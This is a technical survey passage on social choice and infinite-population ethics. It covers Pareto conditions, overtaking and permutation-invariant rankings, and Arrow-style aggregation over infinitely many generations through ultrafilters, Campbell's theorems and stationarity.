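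Lauwers builds the collection by taking an infinite set of dates, such as 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, and using them to cut time into blocks. One stream gives 1 to the odd-numbered blocks, and the other gives 1 to the even-numbered blocks. The set of dates belongs to the collection if the second stream is better. In that case, deleting the first date makes the two streams trade places, apart from the loss of the opening block, so the first stream is now better. If the first stream was better to begin with, Lauwers deletes dates until the second comes out ahead. If the two tie, Lauwers deletes dates until the first comes out ahead. Every set in the collection therefore has an infinite subset outside it, and every set outside the collection has an infinite subset inside it.

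Neither Zame's theorem nor Lauwers's contains the other. Zame's is stronger when welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, because it assumes only weak Pareto, which is a weaker condition than the one Lauwers uses. When welfare can only be 0 or 1, Zame's theorem requires strong Pareto and Lauwers's doesn't.

### Asking for less than strong Pareto

Weak Pareto allows a numerical function for some sets of welfare levels, as Basu and Mitra showed in 2007. If the possible levels are 0, 1, 2, ..., we can score each stream by the welfare of its worst-off generation, since this score rises whenever every generation gains. This score fails if welfare can be any number from 0 to 1. Every generation is better off in (1, ½, ⅓, ...) than in (½, ⅓, ¼, ...), but neither stream has a worst-off generation, and the infimum of welfare is 0 in both.

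In 2011 Ram Sewak Dubey and Mitra showed that a function satisfying finite anonymity and weak Pareto exists if and only if the set of levels contains no subset ordered like the integers, which have neither a lowest nor a highest member. When the levels are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, scoring each stream by its best-off generation gives such a function. No such function exists when the levels are the interval from 0 to 1, because the interval contains ..., ⅛, ¼, ½, ¾, ⅞, ....

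The table combines results from Dubey and colleagues and from Dubey and Laguzzi. Each row gives a Pareto condition, defined by which generations must gain, with nobody losing, before one stream has to count as better than another.

| Who must gain | Levels that allow a numerical function with finite anonymity |
|---|---|
| At least one generation (strong Pareto) | None |
| Infinitely many generations | None |
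| Enough that their share of the first n generations keeps returning above some positive level | None |
| Enough that this share eventually stays above some positive level | Any finite set |
| Enough that this share approaches 100% | Any finite set |
| All but finitely many generations (almost weak Pareto) | Any set with no subset ordered like the integers |
| Every generation (weak Pareto) | Any set with no subset ordered like the integers |

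"None" here assumes at least two possible levels.

The row for almost weak Pareto gives Dubey and Laguzzi's result of October 2026. Strengthening weak Pareto to almost weak Pareto does not change which sets of levels allow a numerical function. They also show that when the levels contain a subset ordered like the integers, every ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto is non-constructive. Under these two conditions, a planner who has to give up a numerical function therefore cannot use an explicit ranking instead.

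These results are hard to justify ethically as a way to avoid the impossibility theorems. Almost weak Pareto doesn't require us to prefer a policy that helps every second generation forever and harms nobody. And whether a fair ranking exists shouldn't depend on whether welfare comes in whole units or varies continuously.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

The most common reply is to give up completeness instead. Explicit rankings that satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto are then easy to find. The best known is the *overtaking criterion*, which ranks one stream above another if its running total is always higher from some date on, and treats them as equally good if their running totals are equal from some date on.

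Suppose that the first two generations can each give up one unit of welfare so that everybody after them gains a tenth of a unit:

- Consume = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...)
- Invest = (0, 0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, ...)

After 22 generations both totals are 22. After 23 they are 23 and 23.1, and the second total stays ahead from then on, so the criterion ranks investing higher. But it cannot rank (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) against (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...), because the difference between their running totals repeats the cycle 1, 0, −1, 0 forever.

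The overtaking criterion usually cannot rank two streams drawn at random, because the difference between their running totals is a random walk, which almost certainly changes sign infinitely often. Zame's faulty theorem does hold for measurable rankings such as overtaking. However, policies are not random draws, and many resemble the investment example. In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) proved that no numerical welfare function preserves the criterion's rankings.

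A different objection is that overtaking depends on the order of generations. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, argue that impartiality should rule this out, and that infinitely many people in a single generation may have no natural order. Their condition, *permutation invariance*, requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when we rearrange both in the same way, even if infinitely many generations move. It doesn't require a stream to be as good as its own rearrangement, which would conflict with strong Pareto for some infinite rearrangements.

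Overtaking violates permutation invariance. It ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) above (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) because the first stream's running total is always ahead by at least 1. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s, and each has 1s exactly where the other has 0s, so a rearrangement of generations can exchange them. Permutation invariance would then require the second stream to rank above the first as well.

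The same kind of exchange shows that permutation invariance and strong Pareto rule out completeness, a result Goodman and Lederman credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Let x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Neither can be better, because a rearrangement exchanges them. If they tied, lowering generation 1 in x from 1 to 0 would make x worse than y, by strong Pareto. But the lowered stream still has infinitely many 1s, and a rearrangement can exchange it with y too, so it cannot be worse. Therefore x and y are unranked. On this view, a ranking has gaps because it treats everybody equally, not because economists haven't found the right criterion.

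Goodman and Lederman study the ranking that adds up the differences between two streams and compares the streams only if the result doesn't depend on the order of addition. They prove that when the only welfare levels are 0 and 1, this is the largest ranking satisfying their two conditions, meaning that it counts one stream as at least as good as another whenever any such ranking does. No ranking that satisfies the conditions can therefore compare two streams that this one leaves unranked. The result extends to streams that each contain finitely many different levels if we add *quasi-independence*, which requires that if one stream is at least as good as another, it remains so after we average both with the same third stream in the same proportions.

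The argument depends heavily on quasi-independence. It seems natural to prefer (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and Goodman and Lederman describe a ranking that does so while satisfying strong Pareto and permutation invariance. But suppose that the first stream is at least as good as the second. If the generations are divided into four infinite classes, both streams can be rearranged so that one class gets the 2s in the first stream and the other three get the 1s in the second. Do this four times, with a different class getting the 2s each time, and average the results. Every generation now averages ½ in the first stream and ¾ in the second, so the second average is better, even though the first stream was at least as good in all four comparisons. Quasi-independence rules this out. Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that the condition also excludes giving priority to equality, and that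 their ranking is no longer the largest when a single stream can contain infinitely many welfare levels.

Permutation invariance has a serious drawback of its own. Compare a future in which 999 of every 1,000 generations get 1 and the other gets 0 with a future in which only one of every 1,000 gets 1 and the rest get 0. The invariance condition and strong Pareto leave the two unranked, while the overtaking criterion ranks the first higher. Someone who thinks the first is obviously better has to let the order of generations matter, at least as a way of measuring how common good lives are, though this need not involve caring less about later people.

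*Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys another defence of incomplete rankings, based on finding a core that every ranking with certain desirable properties must agree with. People who would fill the gaps differently can still accept the core's comparisons. For streams with finitely many levels, Goodman and Lederman's ranking is such a core as well as a maximum. Basu and Mitra showed in 2007 that it is the smallest ranking satisfying strong Pareto, finite anonymity and a condition on adding the same amounts to both streams. Pivato and Fleurbaey also cover overtaking and averaging criteria, which rank more pairs of streams but require further assumptions.

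Allowing incomplete rankings doesn't solve the problem of the endless list of plans that reward waiting ever longer. Any two of these plans differ for only finitely many generations, so overtaking and the summing criterion both rank every pair, and there is still no best plan.

Writers on the long-run future have mostly taken the theorems as a reason to use incomplete criteria. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Basu and Mitra's theorem to argue that utilitarians cannot extend their view to infinite populations with a numerical function. It then discusses discounting and overtaking, and derives overtaking from strong Pareto, finite anonymity and two further conditions. One of these is that a stream is better than another if it is better no matter when we cut both off. This condition already gives the order of time a special role, so the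 derivation won't persuade anyone who shares Goodman and Lederman's view of impartiality.

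## When does Arrow's theorem make one generation a dictator?

Every ranking discussed so far compares utility streams. Campbell's papers from 1989 to 1992 are instead about combining the preference orderings of infinitely many generations into one social ranking. Arrow proved that with finitely many people, any aggregation rule that meets his other conditions has a dictator. Such a rule need not have a dictator when there are infinitely many people.

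### Decisive coalitions

A coalition is *decisive* if society strictly prefers one option to another whenever all its members do, whatever anybody else wants. A dictator is a decisive coalition of one. The standard proof of Arrow's theorem, as Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, outline it, starts with a large decisive coalition and shrinks it. Weak Pareto makes the whole society decisive. Now split any decisive coalition into two parts, and suppose that people rank three options as follows:

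- First part: ABC
- Second part: BCA
- Everybody outside the coalition: CAB

The whole coalition prefers B to C, so society does too. If society also prefers A to C, the first part has prevailed, because everybody else prefers C to A. If not, society ranks C at least as high as A, so by transitivity it prefers B to A, and only the second part has that preference. Either way, one part has prevailed on one pair against everybody else. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, it also prevails in every profile with the same preferences on that pair. A longer argument of the same kind extends this to all pairs, so that part is decisive.

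Repeatedly splitting a decisive coalition ends with a single person in a finite society, but may never end in an infinite one. For example, the coalitions {1, 2, 3, ...}, {2, 3, 4, ...}, {3, 4, 5, ...} and so on could all be decisive, even though no generation belongs to every one of them.

Peter Fishburn published this observation in 1970, although Bossert and Suzumura report that Julian Blau had known about such rules by 1960. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann in 1972, and Bengt Hansson in 1976, then worked out the structure behind them. Under Arrow's conditions other than the ban on dictators, the decisive coalitions always form an *ultrafilter*, a family of coalitions with three properties:

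- The empty coalition does not belong to it.
- Of any coalition and its complement (everybody outside the coalition), exactly one belongs to it.
- If two coalitions belong to it, so does the coalition of their common members.

In a finite society, every ultrafilter consists of all the coalitions that include one particular person, who is the dictator. An infinite society also allows *free* ultrafilters, which contain no finite coalition. Under a free ultrafilter, any coalition that includes all but finitely many generations is decisive.

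### A society without a dictator

Hansson also proved the converse, that every ultrafilter comes from some aggregation rule. One such rule ranks x at least as high as y if the coalition of generations that do so is in the ultrafilter. Independence holds because only preferences between x and y matter. For transitivity, suppose the ultrafilter contains both the coalition that ranks x at least as high as y and the coalition that ranks y at least as high as z. It then also contains the coalition of their common members, all of whom rank x at least as high as z.

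If the ultrafilter is free, the preferences of any finite set of generations, even the first million, have no effect on the social ranking. Swapping preferences among finitely many generations therefore never changes the ranking, which resembles finite anonymity. But the rule treats these generations alike only by giving none of them any weight on its own. If generation 5 prefers x to y and everybody else is indifferent, society is indifferent too.

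Larger groups are not treated equally. Either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered generations are decisive, but not both. If we sort the generations into 1,000 classes by the last three digits of their numbers, exactly one class is decisive, so one generation in every thousand can overrule all the others. We can keep splitting the decisive class in the same way without end. Kirman and Sondermann spoke of "invisible dictators". Herzberg and Eckert (2010), in *Impossibility results for infinite-electorate abstract aggregation rules*, add that choosing one free ultrafilter from the many that exist is arbitrary. Nobody can define one explicitly, since the proof that they exist relies on a form of the axiom of choice, as did Svensson's proof for orderings of utility streams.

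Under these rules, society's ranking can also reverse abruptly at the limit of a sequence of plans. Suppose each generation cares only about its own welfare and wants more of it. Let plan n give 1 to the first n generations and 0 to the rest, and compare it with a constant plan that gives everybody ½. All but n generations prefer the constant plan, so society does too, however large n is. But as n grows, the plans converge date by date to (1, 1, 1, ...), which everybody, and therefore society, prefers to the constant plan.

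Switching to the sup distance, in which these plans don't converge to (1, 1, 1, ...), doesn't solve the problem. Let y = (½, ¼, ⅛, ...), and suppose we replace its first n entries with 0. Only finitely many generations lose, so society ranks the altered stream as equal to y for every n. As n grows, the altered streams converge to (0, 0, 0, ...) in the sup, Campbell, Svensson and product metrics, but every generation prefers y to (0, 0, 0, ...).

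A free ultrafilter can also leave society without a best option even when every generation has one. Suppose a fund grows until somebody opens it, then pays every generation from that point on the same amount, which is larger the later the fund opens. Each generation wants the fund opened in its own lifetime, since an earlier opening pays it less and a later one pays it nothing. But all generations after the tenth prefer opening in generation 11 to opening in generation 10, and the same is true at every later date. Society therefore always prefers to wait longer, although never opening the fund is worse than opening it at any date. This is the same endless list of plans as in the discussion of effectiveness, but here it arises without comparing welfare between generations.

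For some date k to be socially best, the ultrafilter would have to contain the coalition of generations that don't prefer date k + 1 to date k. That coalition has only k members, and repeatedly splitting a finite coalition in an ultrafilter eventually leaves a single generation, which is a dictator. Herzberg and Eckert generalize this reasoning, building on work by Luc Lauwers and Luc Van Liedekerke. They show that an Arrovian rule must be dictatorial if it always preserves a property shared by every individual ranking, such as continuity or the existence of a best option.

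### Campbell's theorems on aggregation

In 1989 Campbell replaced continuity with effectiveness, which requires every nonempty compact set to have a best option. *Arrow's theorem for economic environments and effective social preferences* deals with private goods, such as food, which others can't consume once one person has. Society is countable, so its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Earlier extensions of Arrow's theorem to private goods had excluded allocations in which somebody gets nothing. Campbell showed that this exclusion is unnecessary when society is countable and preferences are effective.

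An example shows why the exclusion mattered. Suppose society ranks every allocation in which everybody gets something above every allocation in which somebody gets nothing. Generation 1 decides between any two allocations of the first kind, and society treats all those of the second kind as equally good. If everybody prefers one allocation to another, then everybody gets something in it, so weak Pareto holds. Independence and transitivity hold too. Yet generation 1 isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because it may prefer an allocation that leaves somebody else with nothing to one that gives everybody something, and society will rank the two the other way.

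Effectiveness rules out this rule. Suppose generations 1 and 2 must divide a cake. Generation 1 wants as large a share as possible, but if it takes the whole cake, the allocation drops into the lower class. For any other division there is a better one that leaves generation 2 a little less, so no division is best. The rule gives generation 1 almost all the power of a dictator, so excluding it is a small loss. Campbell concluded that dictatorship over private goods does not result only from excluding zero allocations, and called for a rigorous theory of the tradeoff between equity and efficiency.

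His next theorem concerned weak Pareto. Malawski and Zhou (1994), in *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle*, observe that many results in social choice do not need that condition, such as Robert Wilson's 1972 theorem. Wilson's theorem can be stated with *strict nonimposition*, which requires that for any two options, society prefers the first to the second under at least one profile. A finite society then has either a dictator or an *inverse dictator*, a person whose strict preferences society always reverses.

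Campbell (1990), in *Intergenerational social choice without the Pareto principle*, studied Wilson's problem for a society of many generations. According to Herzberg and Eckert, his theorem excludes every nondictatorial rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions and preserves continuity, whatever the size of the population. Their summary includes weak Pareto among Arrow's conditions. Without weak Pareto, a rule that reverses generation 1's preferences, or one that ignores everyone's, can also satisfy independence and preserve continuity.

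Campbell's (1992) *Transitive Social Choice in Economic Environments* considers finite societies in which people have standard economic preferences over private goods. It shows that if the social ranking is continuous and transitive, a rule satisfies independence if and only if it is constant, dictatorial or inversely dictatorial. A constant rule produces the same ranking for every profile.

Campbell's other 1992 theorem requires society's ranking to be only *quasitransitive*. Strict preferences must be transitive, but ties need not be, so society may tie x with y and y with z and still prefer x to z. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard had shown that with finitely many people, weakening transitivity in this way replaces the dictator with an *oligarchy*. Society prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch strictly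 prefers the other.

*Quasitransitive intergenerational choice for economic environments* uses an overlapping generations model, in which each generation is alive for part of the next one's life. Campbell assumed strict nonimposition, independence, and strict social preferences that are continuous and transitive. He proved that the rule must then be oligarchical, with a finite oligarchy, although society may reverse some members' preferences before counting them. He reached the same conclusions when the outcomes come from an exchange economy with overlapping generations, and stronger ones when any preferences are possible.

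An example shows why continuity makes an oligarchy finite when streams converge date by date. Suppose everybody is an oligarch, so society prefers one stream to another only when every generation does. Society then prefers (1, 1, 1, ...) to a constant ½. But it doesn't prefer plan n, which gives 1 to the first n generations and less than ½ to later ones, because the later generations object. This violates continuity, since the plans converge to (1, 1, 1, ...) as n grows. The problem doesn't arise if all the oligarchs live before some fixed date, because they all get 1 once n is large enough.

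The reversed members appear because strict nonimposition is weaker than weak Pareto. Suppose generations 1 and 2 are the oligarchs and society reverses generation 2's preferences. Society then prefers x to y when generation 1 prefers x and generation 2 prefers y. If all generations prefer x to y, society has no strict preference, which weak Pareto would forbid.

A finite oligarchy is hardly better than a dictatorship for people in the distant future. A unanimous oligarchy always overrules them, and they cannot block anything.

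Continuity doesn't always have this effect. In aggregation theory, it can also mean that small changes in people's preferences change society's preferences only slightly. Chichilnisky and Heal (1997), in *Social choice with infinite populations*, constructed rules for infinite populations that are continuous in this sense, Paretian and nondictatorial, but they didn't require independence. The rules take the limit of the individual preferences where it exists, and a generalization of it elsewhere. They share a drawback with free ultrafilters, since no finite group of generations can change a limit.

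### Moving every plan forward one period

In 1978 John Ferejohn and Talbot Page added a condition to Arrow's that, unlike his, depends on the order in which generations live. Here each stream lists the outcome in each period, such as A or B, and each generation has preferences over whole streams. *Stationarity* requires that if two streams start with the same outcome, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their social ranking unchanged. The generations' preferences stay as they were.

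A dictatorship of generation 2 fails this test. Suppose generation 2 cares only about its own period and wants A. It prefers (A, A, B, ...) to (A, B, A, ...). Deleting the shared first outcome leaves (A, B, ...) and (B, A, ...), and generation 2 prefers the second of these. Ferejohn and Page proved that generation 1 must be the dictator under any rule that satisfies stationarity and Arrow's other conditions. They left open whether such a rule exists.

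Edward Packel showed in 1980 that it doesn't. Stationarity and weak Pareto are incompatible if generations can have any preferences and the social ranking must be complete, even if the rule violates independence and the ranking is intransitive. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, dropped completeness as well. Their proof uses only one profile. Odd-numbered generations want B in their own period and even-numbered ones want A. All of them care only about their own period, except that generation 1, when its own outcome is the same in two streams, prefers the one with B in period 3. Consider these streams:

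- x = (A, A, B, A, B, A, ...)
- y = (A, B, A, B, A, B, ...)
- z = (B, A, B, A, B, A, ...)

Everybody prefers x to y. Generation 1 gets A in both streams but prefers x because it has B in period 3, and every later generation gets its preferred outcome in x. By weak Pareto, society prefers x to y. Both streams start with A, and deleting it turns x into y and y into z. By stationarity, society must prefer y to z. But everybody gets their preferred outcome in z and the other outcome in y, so by weak Pareto society must prefer z to y.

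Even a dictatorship of generation 1 fails, because generation 1's preferences in this profile are not stationary. Packel avoided the contradiction by requiring them to be stationary. A rule that copies generation 1's preferences then satisfies both Arrow's conditions and stationarity, but any rule that satisfies them must make generation 1 a dictator.

Packel regarded his results as more conceptual than practical, since real decisions seldom follow a rule fixed in advance for every possible profile. That is a fair objection to requiring a rule to handle all possible preferences, especially when the proof depends on a generation with an odd preference about period 3. But Arrow required this because we may have to choose a rule before we know what people want, and we know very little about what people will want in 500 years.

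Arrow also accepted that if people care only about their own consumption, a rule needs to handle only preferences of that kind. Le Breton and Weymark find that even with such restrictions, some version of the impossibility remains in most economic settings. The main exception is when the options lie along a single line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point.

Bossert and Suzumura also studied the case where each generation cares only about its own period. Stationarity and weak Pareto are then compatible. For example, society could judge every period by generation 1's tastes, with earlier periods taking priority. But this rule can rank one stream above another when every generation is indifferent between them, because it applies generation 1's tastes to periods when other people live.

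They attribute the problem to stationarity, which deletes generation 1's period but leaves its preferences in the profile. Their revised condition removes generation 1 from the profile along with the shared outcome, so generation 2 becomes the new generation 1. They combine it with weak Pareto, independence and *Pareto indifference*, which requires society to be indifferent whenever everyone is. With selfish generations, the decisive coalitions again form an ultrafilter.

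The same three streams show which generations must be decisive. Suppose now that every generation wants A in its own period, so that removing generation 1 leaves an identical profile. If the even-numbered generations were decisive, society would prefer x to y, since they get A in x and B in y. Deleting the first period and generation 1 would then make society prefer y to z. But the even-numbered generations get A in z and B in y, so society would also have to prefer z to y. This contradiction means that the even-numbered generations cannot be decisive.

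The odd-numbered generations must therefore be decisive. Suppose all the generations after the first were decisive too. Then generations 3, 5, 7 and so on, which belong to both coalitions, would also be decisive. They get A in y and B in x, so society would prefer y to x, and after the deletion it would prefer z to y. But they also get A in y and B in z, so society would have to prefer y to z, which is a contradiction. Hence the generations after the first are not decisive together, and by the second property of an ultrafilter, generation 1 is decisive alone.

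If generation 1 is indifferent between two streams, Pareto indifference lets us give it the same outcome in both without changing how society ranks them. We can then delete its period, and generation 2 decides. Repeating this gives a *chronological dictatorship*, in which society adopts the strict preference of the earliest generation that has one. Bossert and Suzumura proved that no other rule meets their conditions. If every generation prefers a higher number, this rule is the lexicographic ordering of utility streams. They consider it a strength that their theorems assume neither continuity nor anonymity.

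The revised condition is still stronger than a ban on reversing rankings as time passes. If generations are selfish and society picks a free ultrafilter and keeps the same people decisive, removing a shared first period and the generation that lived in it never reverses a ranking. The contradiction above arises only because each new society has to renumber its generations from 1 before applying the original rule, which turns the even-numbered generations into odd-numbered ones. A planner who doesn't renumber them can avoid a dictator, but only with a rule that nobody can write down.

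Packel thought his results also cast doubt on discounting. He argued that a discounted sum implies stationarity, so any discount rate, however low, amounts to giving the first generation dictatorial power. He qualified this by noting that people apply discount rates in more specialized ways. But even in theory, a discounted sum of welfare doesn't make generation 1 a dictator. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking half a unit from generation 1 to give generation 2 a whole unit raises the sum by 0.49, against generation 1's wishes. Generation 1 can be overruled because the sum depends on the sizes of gains and losses. Arrow's rules use only orderings, so they can't distinguish this transfer from one that takes almost everything from generation 1 and barely helps generation 2.
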